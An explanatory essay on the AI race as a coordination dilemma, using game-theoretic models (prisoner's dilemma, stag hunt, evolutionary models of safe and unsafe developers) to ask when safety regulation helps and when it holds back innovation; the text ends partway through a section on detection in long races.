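# The AI race as a coordination dilemma: when regulation helps and when it holds back innovation

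## What the dilemma is, and the ideas needed to follow it

An AI race is a competition among developers, usually companies and sometimes states, to be the first to build a more capable artificial intelligence system. Coming first can pay well, because the winner may get early access to scarce hardware, data and research talent, as well as customers who later find it costly to switch (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*). Safety work takes time because a developer has to test its system, study how people could misuse it, and sometimes delay or abandon a product. A company that does this work while its rivals skip it may come second, so each company has a reason to do less than it would without rivals. Most models of the problem reduce the decision to two options: safe development, in which a company follows a given set of safety and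 ethics precautions, which takes money and time, and unsafe development, in which it skips them to move faster.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing", which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. As Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the heads of other American AI firms soon voiced support, including Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. This support does not guarantee that firms will slow down, because each may still think that if it does, a rival will press ahead. Critics also warned that government intervention could mainly protect the firms already in the market.

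None of this makes a race to the bottom on safety inevitable. Askell and colleagues concede that latecomers often do better than pioneers, since they can build on the leader's research and wait until the market and its rules are clearer. When that is the case, developers gain less from speed, and so have less reason to cut corners. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic AI risks, lists other factors that can offset competitive pressure, including legal liability and the commercial value of a reliable product.

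### Two games with different remedies

Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. A payoff is a number that expresses how good an outcome is for one player, here a developer, taking into account everything the player cares about, including profit, reputation and the chance of an accident. A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium is stable, but it need not be good for anyone. In a social dilemma, players who each pursue their own interest can end up with an outcome that is worse for all of them than another they could have reached.

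The best-known social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation first ran as an experiment in 1950. Its name comes from a story about two prisoners. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both confess. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives payoffs for two rivals deciding whether to race. The same payoffs can be used for two companies choosing between safe and unsafe development. In each cell, company A's payoff comes first.

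| | B is safe | B is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A is safe** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A is unsafe** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B is safe, A gets 3 by being safe and 4 by being unsafe. If B is unsafe, A gets 0 by being safe and 2 by being unsafe. A does better by being unsafe either way, and B faces the same payoffs. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to be unsafe and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both were safe. A promise to be safe would not help by itself, since each company would still gain by breaking it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum caution that only the order of the payoffs is meaningful. They present the table as how advocates of racing see the situation, a view they go on to dispute.

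The stag hunt, named after a passage in Rousseau, differs in one respect. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), an entry last revised in 2025, gives typical payoffs, which read as follows when safe development takes the place of the stag:

| | B is safe | B is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A is safe** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
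| **A is unsafe** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If B is safe, A now does best by being safe too, getting 4 rather than 3, and if B is unsafe, A does best by being unsafe. There are two equilibria, one with both companies safe and one with both unsafe. Both companies prefer the safe one, but doubt about what the other will do can keep them from reaching it. Let *p* be the probability, in A's view, that B will be safe. Safe development then gives A an expected payoff of 4*p*, and unsafe development gives 3 for certain, so A should be safe only if *p* is above three quarters. This threshold depends on the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order. The prisoner's dilemma has no such threshold. Safe development there gives 3*p*, and unsafe development gives 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 2*p*, which is larger for every possible *p*.

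Good evidence that a rival is being careful can therefore change a company's choice in a stag hunt, while in a prisoner's dilemma the payoffs themselves have to change. Askell and colleagues consider the stag hunt the easier problem because any adjustment that solves the prisoner's dilemma would also solve the stag hunt, but only some of the adjustments that solve the stag hunt would solve the prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, matches races for capability to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. Which game better describes the AI race is disputed.

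Both tables are crude. They show a single decision, but companies make safety decisions repeatedly, and a company that expects to face the same rivals next year has some reason to build trust and avoid retaliation. Askell and colleagues think that one-off games make the problem look harder than it is. They add that these simple games also leave out that precautions come in degrees, that a company can neglect safety without meaning to, and that its rivals may be unable to tell whether it has kept an agreement.

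### Harm to people outside the race

The payoffs described so far are the developers' own. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the decision. Askell and colleagues use the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles with a possible brake fault. A brake failure could injure the buyer, who may then stop buying Volkswagens, but it could also injure a pedestrian who was never a customer. In AI, external harm is damage from unsafe development that falls on people other than the developer who caused it. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cite the victims of sexual images made with AI without their consent. They write that companies have less incentive to invest in preventing harm when it is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source.

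An externality and a social dilemma are separate problems, and either can occur without the other. A developer with no rivals can still harm outsiders, and companies can be stuck in a dilemma that benefits the public. In a price war, every seller would be better off if all kept prices high, but each gains by undercutting the rest, so customers pay less. Governments enforce antitrust law partly to stop companies from escaping that dilemma. Even if all AI companies would like to go slower, that alone does not justify regulating AI development. The case for regulation also depends on how their speed affects everyone else.

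Pharmaceutical companies also profit from reaching the market early, but they do not usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulators, courts and customers already make companies in established industries bear more of the cost of safety failures. All three put weaker pressure on AI developers. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, and courts may struggle to assign blame for harm involving several companies.

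### From two developers to many

An N-player game is a game with any number of players. Models of the AI race usually have two, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) acknowledges that the real contest, unlike its own model, may also involve private actors and smaller states. The number of races is also uncertain. Researchers who model them wrote in The Conversation that there are in practice hundreds of AI races with different objectives, from digital marketing to military hardware.

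*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends a two-company race to N companies. The company with the most progress at the end takes the whole prize, and companies that tie for the lead split it. Each added company is therefore another that could take the prize or a share of it.

They also weaken each company's stake in the common good. The standard illustration is the public goods game, in which players contribute to a pot that grows and is then shared equally. Suppose ten developers can each spend one unit of money on precautions that protect the whole industry's reputation, and each unit spent produces three units of benefit, split equally among the ten. If everyone contributes, each company ends up with 3. If nobody does, each keeps its 1. But a company gets back only 0.3 from its own unit, so it gains 0.7 by holding back, whatever the others do. If one company holds back while nine contribute,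 it ends up with 3.7 and the others get 2.7 each. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by holding back, even though all would do better if everyone contributed. The temptation grows with the size of the group, because with thirty developers the return on a company's own unit falls to 0.1.

Larger numbers make coordination harder in a stag hunt in another way. Suppose the payoffs are those in the second table, but there are ten developers and a single unsafe one is enough to spoil the result for all the safe ones. A company is then better off being safe only if there is at least a three-quarters chance that all nine rivals will be safe too. If each rival is safe with a probability of 90 per cent, independently of the others, the chance that all nine are is only about 39 per cent. To reach three quarters, the company would have to be about 97 per cent sure of each of them.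 Many companies can therefore fail to coordinate even though every one of them prefers the safe outcome and thinks each of the others is likely to be safe. Some group problems are less fragile, because it is enough that most members hold back.

In others, the best result is partial restraint. The ecologist Garrett Hardin's "tragedy of the commons" concerns herders who ruin a shared pasture because each gains from adding cattle while all share the damage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a pasture nobody uses is not ideal either. The total benefit is highest when some cattle graze, so a rule strong enough to overcome the temptation to add more can leave too few cattle on the pasture.

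### The regulator's two errors

A rule can remove a dilemma by changing the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose a regulator fines unsafe development 3.5 and always collects the fine. A company with a safe rival then gets 0.5 from unsafe development and 3 from safe development. With an unsafe rival, it gets −1.5 from unsafe development and 0 from safe development. Both companies therefore choose safety, neither pays the fine, and each gets 3 instead of 2.

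Swapping two of the numbers gives the companies 2 each if both are safe and 3 each if both are unsafe. This might describe a technology with modest risks and benefits that arrive much sooner without the precautions. Each company still does better by skipping precautions, whatever its rival does, but now they are also both better off if both skip them. Game theorists call this a deadlock, although there is no problem to fix. The same fine would make both companies safe, but it would leave each of them 1 worse off. In both cases, the two companies would be cutting corners before the rule, so an observer couldn't tell from their conduct alone whether a rule would help.

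Effects on outsiders can again change whether the fine is worthwhile. In the deadlock, the two companies together gain 2 from being unsafe. If their haste harms outsiders by more than 2, the fine is worthwhile. If it benefits outsiders, for example through earlier cancer diagnosis, the total loss from the fine is larger than the companies' own loss.

Precautionary regulation means rules that a government imposes before anyone has established how large or likely a harm is. Over-regulation means restraint that lowers the total welfare of developers and outsiders, because the development it prevents would have done more good than harm. A precautionary rule isn't necessarily over-regulation, because it is defined by what people knew when they made it and may prove to have been right. A rule based on plenty of evidence may also be too strict.

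A regulator can go wrong in two ways: by leaving a harmful race alone, or by restraining a beneficial one. In *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, a survey that covers models of AI races, Han (2022) says that neither over-regulation nor a hands-off approach is adequate. Heavy rules can also change who competes, because they burden small start-ups more than large companies. Restraining a beneficial race is the harder error to notice afterwards, because the victims of an accident can complain, but nobody can identify the patients whom an abandoned diagnostic tool would have helped.

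A government that regulates AI early may adopt rules that do nothing or do harm, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave society unprotected in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Developers hold much of the relevant information, such as what problems arose in training and how their models did in internal tests, and they often have commercial reasons not to publish it. Major laws also take years to pass, while the best systems improve noticeably from month to month.

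Comparable data on developers' safety choices are scarce for the same reasons, and nobody can rerun a race under a different rule. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes the direct evidence on racing and safety as limited. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) finds few attempts to quantify the effects of proposed AI rules. Researchers have therefore turned to formal models, in which they can change one condition at a time and work out what follows.

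## A model of the race, with two developers and with many

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the earliest formal models of an AI race, in which several teams each want to build the first very powerful AI. Each team receives a random level of capability, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every possible precaution). The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety level, wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

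The results depend on how much capability matters and on how much the teams dislike losing to each other, which is called enmity. Capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ. Skipping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score, so it seldom decides who wins when μ is large. Enmity, written *e*, runs from 0 to 1. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. When *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

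If no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own, all N teams choose the same safety level and each has a 1 in N chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety level slightly becomes a little more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster in the 1 in N cases where it would have won anyway. Adding teams makes those cases rarer, so lowering safety adds less risk while improving the team's chance of winning by the same amount. The gain and the added risk balance at a safety level of μ/(*e*N), or at full safety if that fraction is above 1. With μ and *e* both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50 per cent chance of disaster, and five teams choose 0.2, for an 80 per cent chance. If enmity (*e*) falls by half, the chance of disaster falls to zero with two teams and to 60 per cent with five.

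More surprisingly, knowledge makes the race more dangerous. The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2 and enmity is 1:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate. When everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts its precautions to stay ahead if the runner-up is close behind. Complete ignorance is always the safest of the three conditions. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and μ are both low. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to complete ignorance, since people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. That is less true now that companies sell their models and anyone can compare them.

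More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they make it safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ at 6, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. With μ at 2, the same change raises it from 19 to 44 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge would usually help, and that splitting them up would help only in very specific situations. Secrecy could also help, but they note that it can undermine the trust an agreement needs.

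### The race, round by round

In that model each team makes one decision, and nobody earns anything before the finish. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, developed a model in which the race has many rounds and developers sell products along the way. It treats safety as a yes-or-no choice. These are its ingredients, with the values that Han and colleagues use in their main example of a short race:

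| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| W | rounds that a safe developer needs to finish | 100 |
| b | market earnings available in each round | 4 |
| B | prize for finishing first | 10,000 |
| c | cost of precautions in each round | 1 |
| s | speed advantage of unsafe development | 1.5 |
| p_r | setback risk for a developer who always skips precautions | varies |

In each round, two developers split the market in proportion to their speed. If one is unsafe and the other safe, the unsafe one gets 60 per cent of the market and the safe one gets 40 per cent, minus the cost of its precautions. The earnings for a single round are as follows.

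| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | b/2 − c = 1 | b/(s + 1) − c = 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | sb/(s + 1) = 2.4 | b/2 = 2 |

On these figures alone, precautions are a waste of money and the game is a deadlock. Developers have a reason to be careful because an unsafe one may suffer a setback, a disaster that wipes out everything it has gained, including the prize. The probability of a setback is p_r for a developer that always skips precautions, and half of p_r for one that skips them half the time. The model also includes a probability, p_fo, that customers find out a developer has been unsafe. If they do, that developer earns nothing in that round, and a safe rival gets the whole market. The unsafe developer loses only its earnings for the round and never the prize, so detection hardly matters when the prize is large.

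Next comes the prize itself. Two safe developers finish together after 100 rounds and get half of it each. An unsafe developer needs only W/s rounds, or about 67, so it beats a safe rival and takes everything. Han and colleagues compare developers by their average payoff per round. For a safe developer, half the prize comes to 50 per round over 100 rounds. For an unsafe one that beats a safe rival, the whole prize comes to 150 per round over 67 rounds, before allowing for the setback. A race counts as short when the prize is worth much more per round than the market is, as it is here, with 100 against 4. The market earnings then make little difference, and without them the payoffs are:

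| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | B/2W | 0 |
| **Unsafe** | (1 − p_r) × sB/W | (1 − p_r) × sB/2W |

With a setback risk of 0.6, two safe developers get 50 each and two unsafe ones get 30 each. If only one is unsafe, it gets 60 and the safe one gets nothing. These payoffs are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma.

### How developers change their minds

Han and colleagues model the race with evolutionary game theory, which biologists first developed to study contests between animals. It assumes that players copy whoever is doing well, whereas most game theory assumes that they work out their best move. The model has a population of 100 developers of three types. Always-safe developers follow the precautions in every round, and always-unsafe developers never do. Conditionally safe developers follow them in the first round and then do whatever their rival did in the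 round before.

From time to time one developer compares its average payoff with another's and may switch to the other's strategy. The probability of switching is 1/(1 + exp(−β × gap)), where the gap is the other developer's average payoff minus its own and β is how strongly developers respond to the gap. If their payoffs are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. With β at 0.1, which Han and colleagues use in most of their examples, it rises to 73 per cent when the other developer is ahead by 10. The probability never falls to zero, so developers sometimes copy a less successful rival. Very occasionally a developer tries a new strategy at random, which may die out or spread to everyone.

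A strategy is risk-dominant over another if a single newcomer who uses it is more likely to take over a population of the other type than the reverse. In a large population, the risk-dominant strategy is the one with the larger sum of what it earns against its own type and what it earns against the other type. With a setback risk of 0.6, safe development scores 50 + 0 and unsafe development scores 60 + 30, so unsafe development is risk-dominant.

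The risk-dominant strategy is the one that does better when half the population uses each. In the previous section's stag hunt, safe development was the better choice only if the other company had at least a three-quarters chance of being safe. That threshold is above one half, so unsafe development is risk-dominant there.

The payoffs in these comparisons include the average loss from setbacks, so developers copy one another as though they had seen how often cutting corners leads to a setback. In a real industry where disasters are rare or slow to appear, a company may see only that its rival is moving faster. Imitation would then favour unsafe development more than it does in the model.

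### The two thresholds

Whether a short race needs regulation depends on two values of the setback risk. The group threshold is the value above which everyone does better if all are safe than if all are unsafe. That requires

B/2W > (1 − p_r) × sB/2W.

The prize and the number of rounds cancel, leaving 1 > s(1 − p_r), or

**p_r > 1 − 1/s.**

Unsafe development reaches the prize s times as fast, but the developer keeps it only with probability 1 − p_r. The threshold for p_r is therefore 1 − 1/s, or about 0.33 when s is 1.5. Including market earnings, and assuming no detection, raises it only to 0.34.

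The competition threshold is the value above which safe development is risk-dominant. By the test above, that requires

B/2W + 0 > (1 − p_r) × (sB/W + sB/2W).

Count in half-prizes. A safe developer gets one of them against a safe rival and none against an unsafe one, while an unsafe developer gets two against a safe rival and one against an unsafe one. The condition is therefore 1 > 3s(1 − p_r), or

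**p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).**

With s at 1.5, this is 1 − 1/4.5, or about 0.78.

The thresholds divide short races into three zones. In the compliance zone, where the setback risk is above 0.78, safe development is best for the group and competition produces it. In the dilemma zone, between 0.33 and 0.78, the group would do better if everyone were safe, but competition makes everyone unsafe. In the innovation zone, below 0.33, unsafe development is best for the group, by the model's accounting, and competition produces it. According to Han and colleagues, rules that enforce safety raise welfare only in the dilemma zone. They have no effect in the compliance zone and may do harm in the innovation zone.

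The payoffs at four levels of risk show that the dilemma zone contains two different games. In every row, a safe developer gets nothing against an unsafe rival.

| Setback risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Game | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 60 | 120 | deadlock | innovation |
| 0.6 | 50 | 30 | 60 | prisoner's dilemma | dilemma |
| 0.7 | 50 | 22.5 | 45 | stag hunt | dilemma |
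| 0.9 | 50 | 7.5 | 15 | stag hunt | compliance |

At a risk of 0.7, a developer with a safe rival would rather be safe too. The population still ends up unsafe, because safe developers do better than unsafe ones only when they make up more than about 82 per cent of it. At a risk of 0.9, this threshold is about 18 per cent, which the population can reach if a few developers switch to being safe by chance.

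That makes the compliance zone less secure than its name suggests. Even at a risk of 0.9, a lone safe developer among unsafe ones gets nothing, while the unsafe ones get 7.5 each. If all developers started out unsafe and calculated their best strategy instead of imitating others, none would have a reason to change. In the model, the population reaches safety because developers sometimes copy a less successful strategy and because the population has plenty of time. A real race may be over before that happens. Han and colleagues partly accept this point, saying that incentives could be useful in the compliance zone while developers are still exploring and not yet imitating the most successful.

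Conditionally safe developers don't change either threshold, because retaliation comes too late in a short race. Such a developer notices that its rival is cutting corners only after the first round, when it has already fallen behind, and the rival takes the whole prize. The results differ in a long race, where the earnings along the way matter more than the prize.

A larger speed advantage raises both thresholds and brings them closer together. If unsafe development is twice as fast, they are 0.5 and 0.83. The dilemma zone is widest when unsafe development is only slightly faster. With s just above 1, it runs from almost 0 to about 0.67, because the winner takes the whole prize however narrow its lead, so even a tiny advantage is worth a large risk. This winner-takes-all assumption suits a patent race better than a market in which the runner-up can also profit.

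To use the thresholds, a regulator would have to know a particular technology's setback risk and speed advantage. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, writes that the data needed to estimate them usually do not exist early in development. The zones are therefore more useful for working out what a regulator would need to know than for classifying an actual race.

### Adding developers

With N developers in one race, safety is still best for the group when p_r is above 1 − 1/s, the same threshold as with two developers. If all are safe, each gets one Nth of the prize. If all are unsafe, each gets one Nth of a prize that arrives s times as fast and survives with a probability of 1 − p_r. The number of developers cancels out when these two payoffs are compared.

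The competition threshold does move. As a strategy spreads through a population, the groups that race against each other go through every possible mix of safe and unsafe developers, and the test for risk dominance gives each mix equal weight. A safe developer gets a share of the prize in only one of them, the one in which everybody is safe, and its share there is 1/N. An unsafe developer gets something in every mix that includes it. It takes the whole prize if it is the only unsafe one, half if there are two, a third if there are three, and so on down to 1/N. These shares add up to

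H_N = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N,

which mathematicians call a harmonic number. Safe development is risk-dominant when 1/N > (1 − p_r) × s × H_N, which gives

**p_r > 1 − 1/(N × H_N × s).**

For two developers, N × H_N is 2 × 1.5, or 3, and the formula is the same as before. With a speed advantage of 1.5, the zones change as follows:

| Developers | Group threshold | Competition threshold | Width of the dilemma zone |
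|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.64 |

With more developers, the dilemma zone grows and the compliance zone shrinks by the same amount. With two developers, competition leads to safe development if the risk of a setback is above 0.78. With ten, the risk has to be above 0.98, which means developers would have to be almost certain of losing everything.

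One developer who skips precautions is enough to cause this, because it deprives all the safe ones of the prize. With ten developers and a setback risk of 0.9, each gets a tenth of the prize, or 10 per round, if all are safe. If one skips the precautions, it has only a 10 per cent chance of keeping what it wins, but it wins the whole prize and wins it sooner, so it averages 15 per round. The other nine get nothing. If all ten skip the precautions, each averages 1.5. The 90 per cent risk of a setback does not deter the first developer because an equal share of the prize is so small among ten.

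Armstrong and colleagues also found that more competitors usually mean more danger, but for a different reason. In their model, a team in a crowded race worries less about its own carelessness because it will probably lose anyway. In Han and colleagues' model, careful developers in a crowded race have less to gain even if everyone cooperates, and there are more rivals who could undermine that cooperation.

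In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, the economists Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar result with a third set of assumptions. They study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited money and computing power between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and with a higher risk of catastrophe.

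In their model, a firm can also expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level the expected value of achieving AGI is negative, but firms race anyway. In an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had raced, so it may as well race and hope to win. Developers cannot end up racing at an expected loss in the model of Han and colleagues, where the worst result for an unsafe developer is to end up with nothing, and a developer who stays safe runs no risk of disaster.

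Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it has opposite effects on the risk of catastrophe above and below the critical number of firms. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can make AGI safer when there are few firms, because developers can then spend more on safety as well as on capability. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in a concentrated industry. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public developer could help in some conditions, even though it adds a competitor. UChicago Harris says this is partly because private firms may become more careful in response.

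Together, the three models give fairly strong reason to think that having more developers is bad for safety when the first to finish takes most of the gains. They are less useful for deciding whether a government should want fewer companies. In the model of Han and colleagues, for example, the prize is the same size however many developers compete, and there are no customers who could suffer from high prices or a lack of choice.

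### Developers who are not all alike

In the models so far, every developer is equally likely to compete with every other. Competition between real companies is less uniform, because some sell products in many markets and others in only one. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) puts the race of Han and colleagues on a network, in which each developer runs a separate two-player race against each of its neighbours and copies only its neighbours.

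Placing developers on a square grid, where each has four neighbours, changed the results very little. Giving each developer eight neighbours also made little difference. In scale-free networks, most developers have a few connections and a small number, called hubs, have a great many. In short races on these networks, safe development survived over a much wider range of setback risks than the thresholds predict. The dilemma zone shrank but did not disappear. The effect was stronger in networks where a developer's neighbours also tend to compete with each other.

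The likely reason is that other developers copy the hubs, which then affects the hubs' own results. Suppose a hub has 20 neighbours, a setback risk of 0.5 and a speed advantage of 1.5. If the hub is unsafe and its neighbours are safe, it gets 75 from each race, or 1,500 in all. When the neighbours see it succeed and become unsafe too, its total falls to 750, less than the 1,000 it would get if they were all safe. A small developer with one or two rivals has much less influence over how they behave.

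A few committed developers can strengthen this effect. Cimpeanu and colleagues made the best-connected developers, or hubs, always develop safely. In the dilemma zone, converting the hubs sharply increased safe development across the network, and converting more developers added little. In the innovation zone, where safety lowers welfare in the model, unsafe development declined much more gradually. A regulator unsure which zone it faces might therefore do less damage by holding a few prominent companies to strict standards than by applying the same standards to everyone. In short races, however, giving the converted developers extra money or speed did not make up for converting too few of them. In long races, converting only the largest hub was usually enough to make everyone safe, even when that lowered welfare.

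Hubs promote safety only if their extra connections give them a higher total payoff. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's total by its number of neighbours, as if every connection took resources to maintain, the results were roughly the same as on the grid. Their networks also have up to about a thousand developers in many separate races, which could describe companies that sell AI products in different markets. If a few companies are all competing for one prize, each is a rival of all the others, and the N-developer thresholds are a better guide.

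### Is faster always better?

The innovation zone depends on how Han and colleagues measure social welfare, which is by the average payoff per round. A prize that arrives after 67 rounds therefore counts for one and a half times as much as the same prize after 100. This may be reasonable if a developer that finishes one product can immediately start on another just as valuable, but it is harder to defend for a race that happens only once.

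Suppose that only the total winnings from a single race matter. Two safe developers get half the prize each, while two unsafe ones do so with a probability of 1 − p_r. Safety is then best for the group at any setback risk above zero, so the innovation zone vanishes. The competition threshold becomes two thirds, whatever the speed advantage, because an unsafe developer still beats a safe one to the prize. All races with a setback risk between zero and two thirds are now in the dilemma zone, including races that a regulator following the original accounting would have left alone.

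A compromise is to count earlier prizes as somewhat more valuable. If the race takes three years with precautions and two years without, and people value a prize 5 per cent more for each year sooner that it arrives, the group threshold is 1 − 1/1.05, or just under 0.05. The threshold returns to the original 0.33 only if they value the prize 50 per cent more for each year. A private company may be that impatient if it is short of money. Such impatience would be strange for society as a whole, unless a delay greatly harms the public, for example because patients die waiting for a treatment. In that case, the argument for speed depends on benefits to people outside the race, which the model does not include.

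This objection matters less for the competition threshold. With a speed advantage of 1.5, the threshold falls from 0.78 to 0.67, so competition still leads developers to act unsafely over a wide range of risks. The model therefore explains how corner-cutting spreads more convincingly than it shows that corner-cutting is often good for everyone.

### Half-measures

Real developers can do some safety tests and skip others, but Cimpeanu and colleagues acknowledge that they study only the extremes of safe and unsafe development. Whether this matters depends on how risk grows as developers skip more precautions. In the original model, the risk grows linearly.

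If all the developers in a group skip precautions on half their steps, a speed advantage of 1.5 lets them move 1.2 times as fast as safe developers. In this example, skipping every precaution carries a setback risk of 0.4. The table shows welfare per round, which is speed times the chance of avoiding a setback, under three assumptions about risk.

| How risk grows | No precautions skipped | Half skipped | All skipped |
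|---|---|---|---|
| In a straight line | 1 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Slowly at first, then faster | 1 | 1.08 | 0.90 |
| Fast at first, then more slowly | 1 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The middle row makes risk proportional to the square of the share of precautions skipped, and the bottom row uses the square root. When risk grows linearly, half-measures are never better for the group than both extremes, and the group threshold remains 1 − 1/s, so a model with only safe and unsafe options leaves out nothing important. If the first few shortcuts are nearly harmless, as in the middle row, the best policy is to require the most useful precautions and drop the rest, an option that a yes-or-no model does not include. If the first few shortcuts add most of the risk, as in the bottom row, a weak rule that developers only half follow may be worse than no rule.

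Other models give developers more options. In *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), competitors can wait until they understand a technology better, or release a less capable version that is safer because they already understand it. Fudenberg and Koh let two firms choose any speed from a full pause to full speed. In their model, the risk of disaster depends on how far the leading firm's capabilities exceed what safety research and institutions can handle, and the first steps past that point add more risk than later ones. When the firms are level, both pause if they are only slightly past that point and both race if they are far past it, since going further then adds little danger. Safety research also continues during a pause and can catch up, a benefit of slowing down that the model of Han and colleagues leaves out.

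## How the length of the race changes what regulation should do

The zones in the previous section describe a short race, in which the prize outweighs everything developers earn along the way. Han and colleagues also study long races, in which B/W, the prize divided by the number of rounds, is far below b, the market earnings per round. If the race in their main example took a million rounds instead of 100, the prize would be worth 0.01 per round, compared with 4 from the market. Because this comparison determines whether a race is long or short, a race that takes ten years can still be short if the prize is large enough.

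Speed decides a short race because the first to finish takes the prize. In a long race, an unsafe developer gains only a larger share of each round's market, and it loses this advantage if its rival also starts cutting corners. With b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and no detection, the average payoffs per round in a very long race are as follows.

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe | Rival conditionally safe |
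|---|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| **Always unsafe** | 2.4 × (1 − p_r) | 2 × (1 − p_r) | 2 × (1 − p_r) |
| **Conditionally safe** | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Conditionally safe developers, who copy their rival's last move, now do much better, because an unsafe rival gets ahead of them for only one round out of a million.

If all developers are safe, each earns 1 per round. If all are unsafe, each earns 2 but keeps it only with a probability of 1 − p_r. Safety is best for the group when 1 > 2(1 − p_r), which means when p_r is above 0.5. In general, the group threshold without detection is

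**p_r > 2c/b,**

or what the two developers together spend on precautions, as a share of the market. The speed advantage has dropped out.

Conditionally safe developers are risk-dominant over unsafe ones when 1 + 2 > 4(1 − p_r), which gives

**p_r > c/b,**

or 0.25. Always-safe developers need a risk above 0.64, because an unsafe rival keeps its larger market share for the whole race.

In a long race's dilemma zone, where the risk is between 0.25 and 0.5, developers in the model are too cautious. At a risk of 0.4, they would each earn 1.2 if all were unsafe and only 1 if all were safe, yet unsafe developers don't outcompete conditionally safe ones. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking there. The dilemma zone in a short race has the opposite problem, too little caution, and calls for rules that enforce safety.

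Their formulas also show where one problem turns into the other:

| Rounds | Prize per round | Group threshold | Threshold for conditionally safe developers | Between the two, developers are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.34 | 0.77 | too careless |
| 2,500 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.62 | too careless |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.44 | about right |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.25 | too cautious |

At 2,500 rounds, the prize per round equals the market, and the race still behaves like a short one. Too much caution appears only when the prize per round is about a quarter of the market or less.

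### What monitoring does in a long race

Detection hardly matters in a short race, but in a long one it can cost an unsafe developer much of its income. The detection probability, p_fo, therefore changes all the thresholds. Each cell in this table gives the setback risk above which the statement at the top of the column holds.

| Detection probability | Safety is best for the group | Conditionally safe developers beat unsafe ones | Always-safe developers beat unsafe ones |
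|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 | any risk |
| 0.75 | any risk | any risk | any risk |

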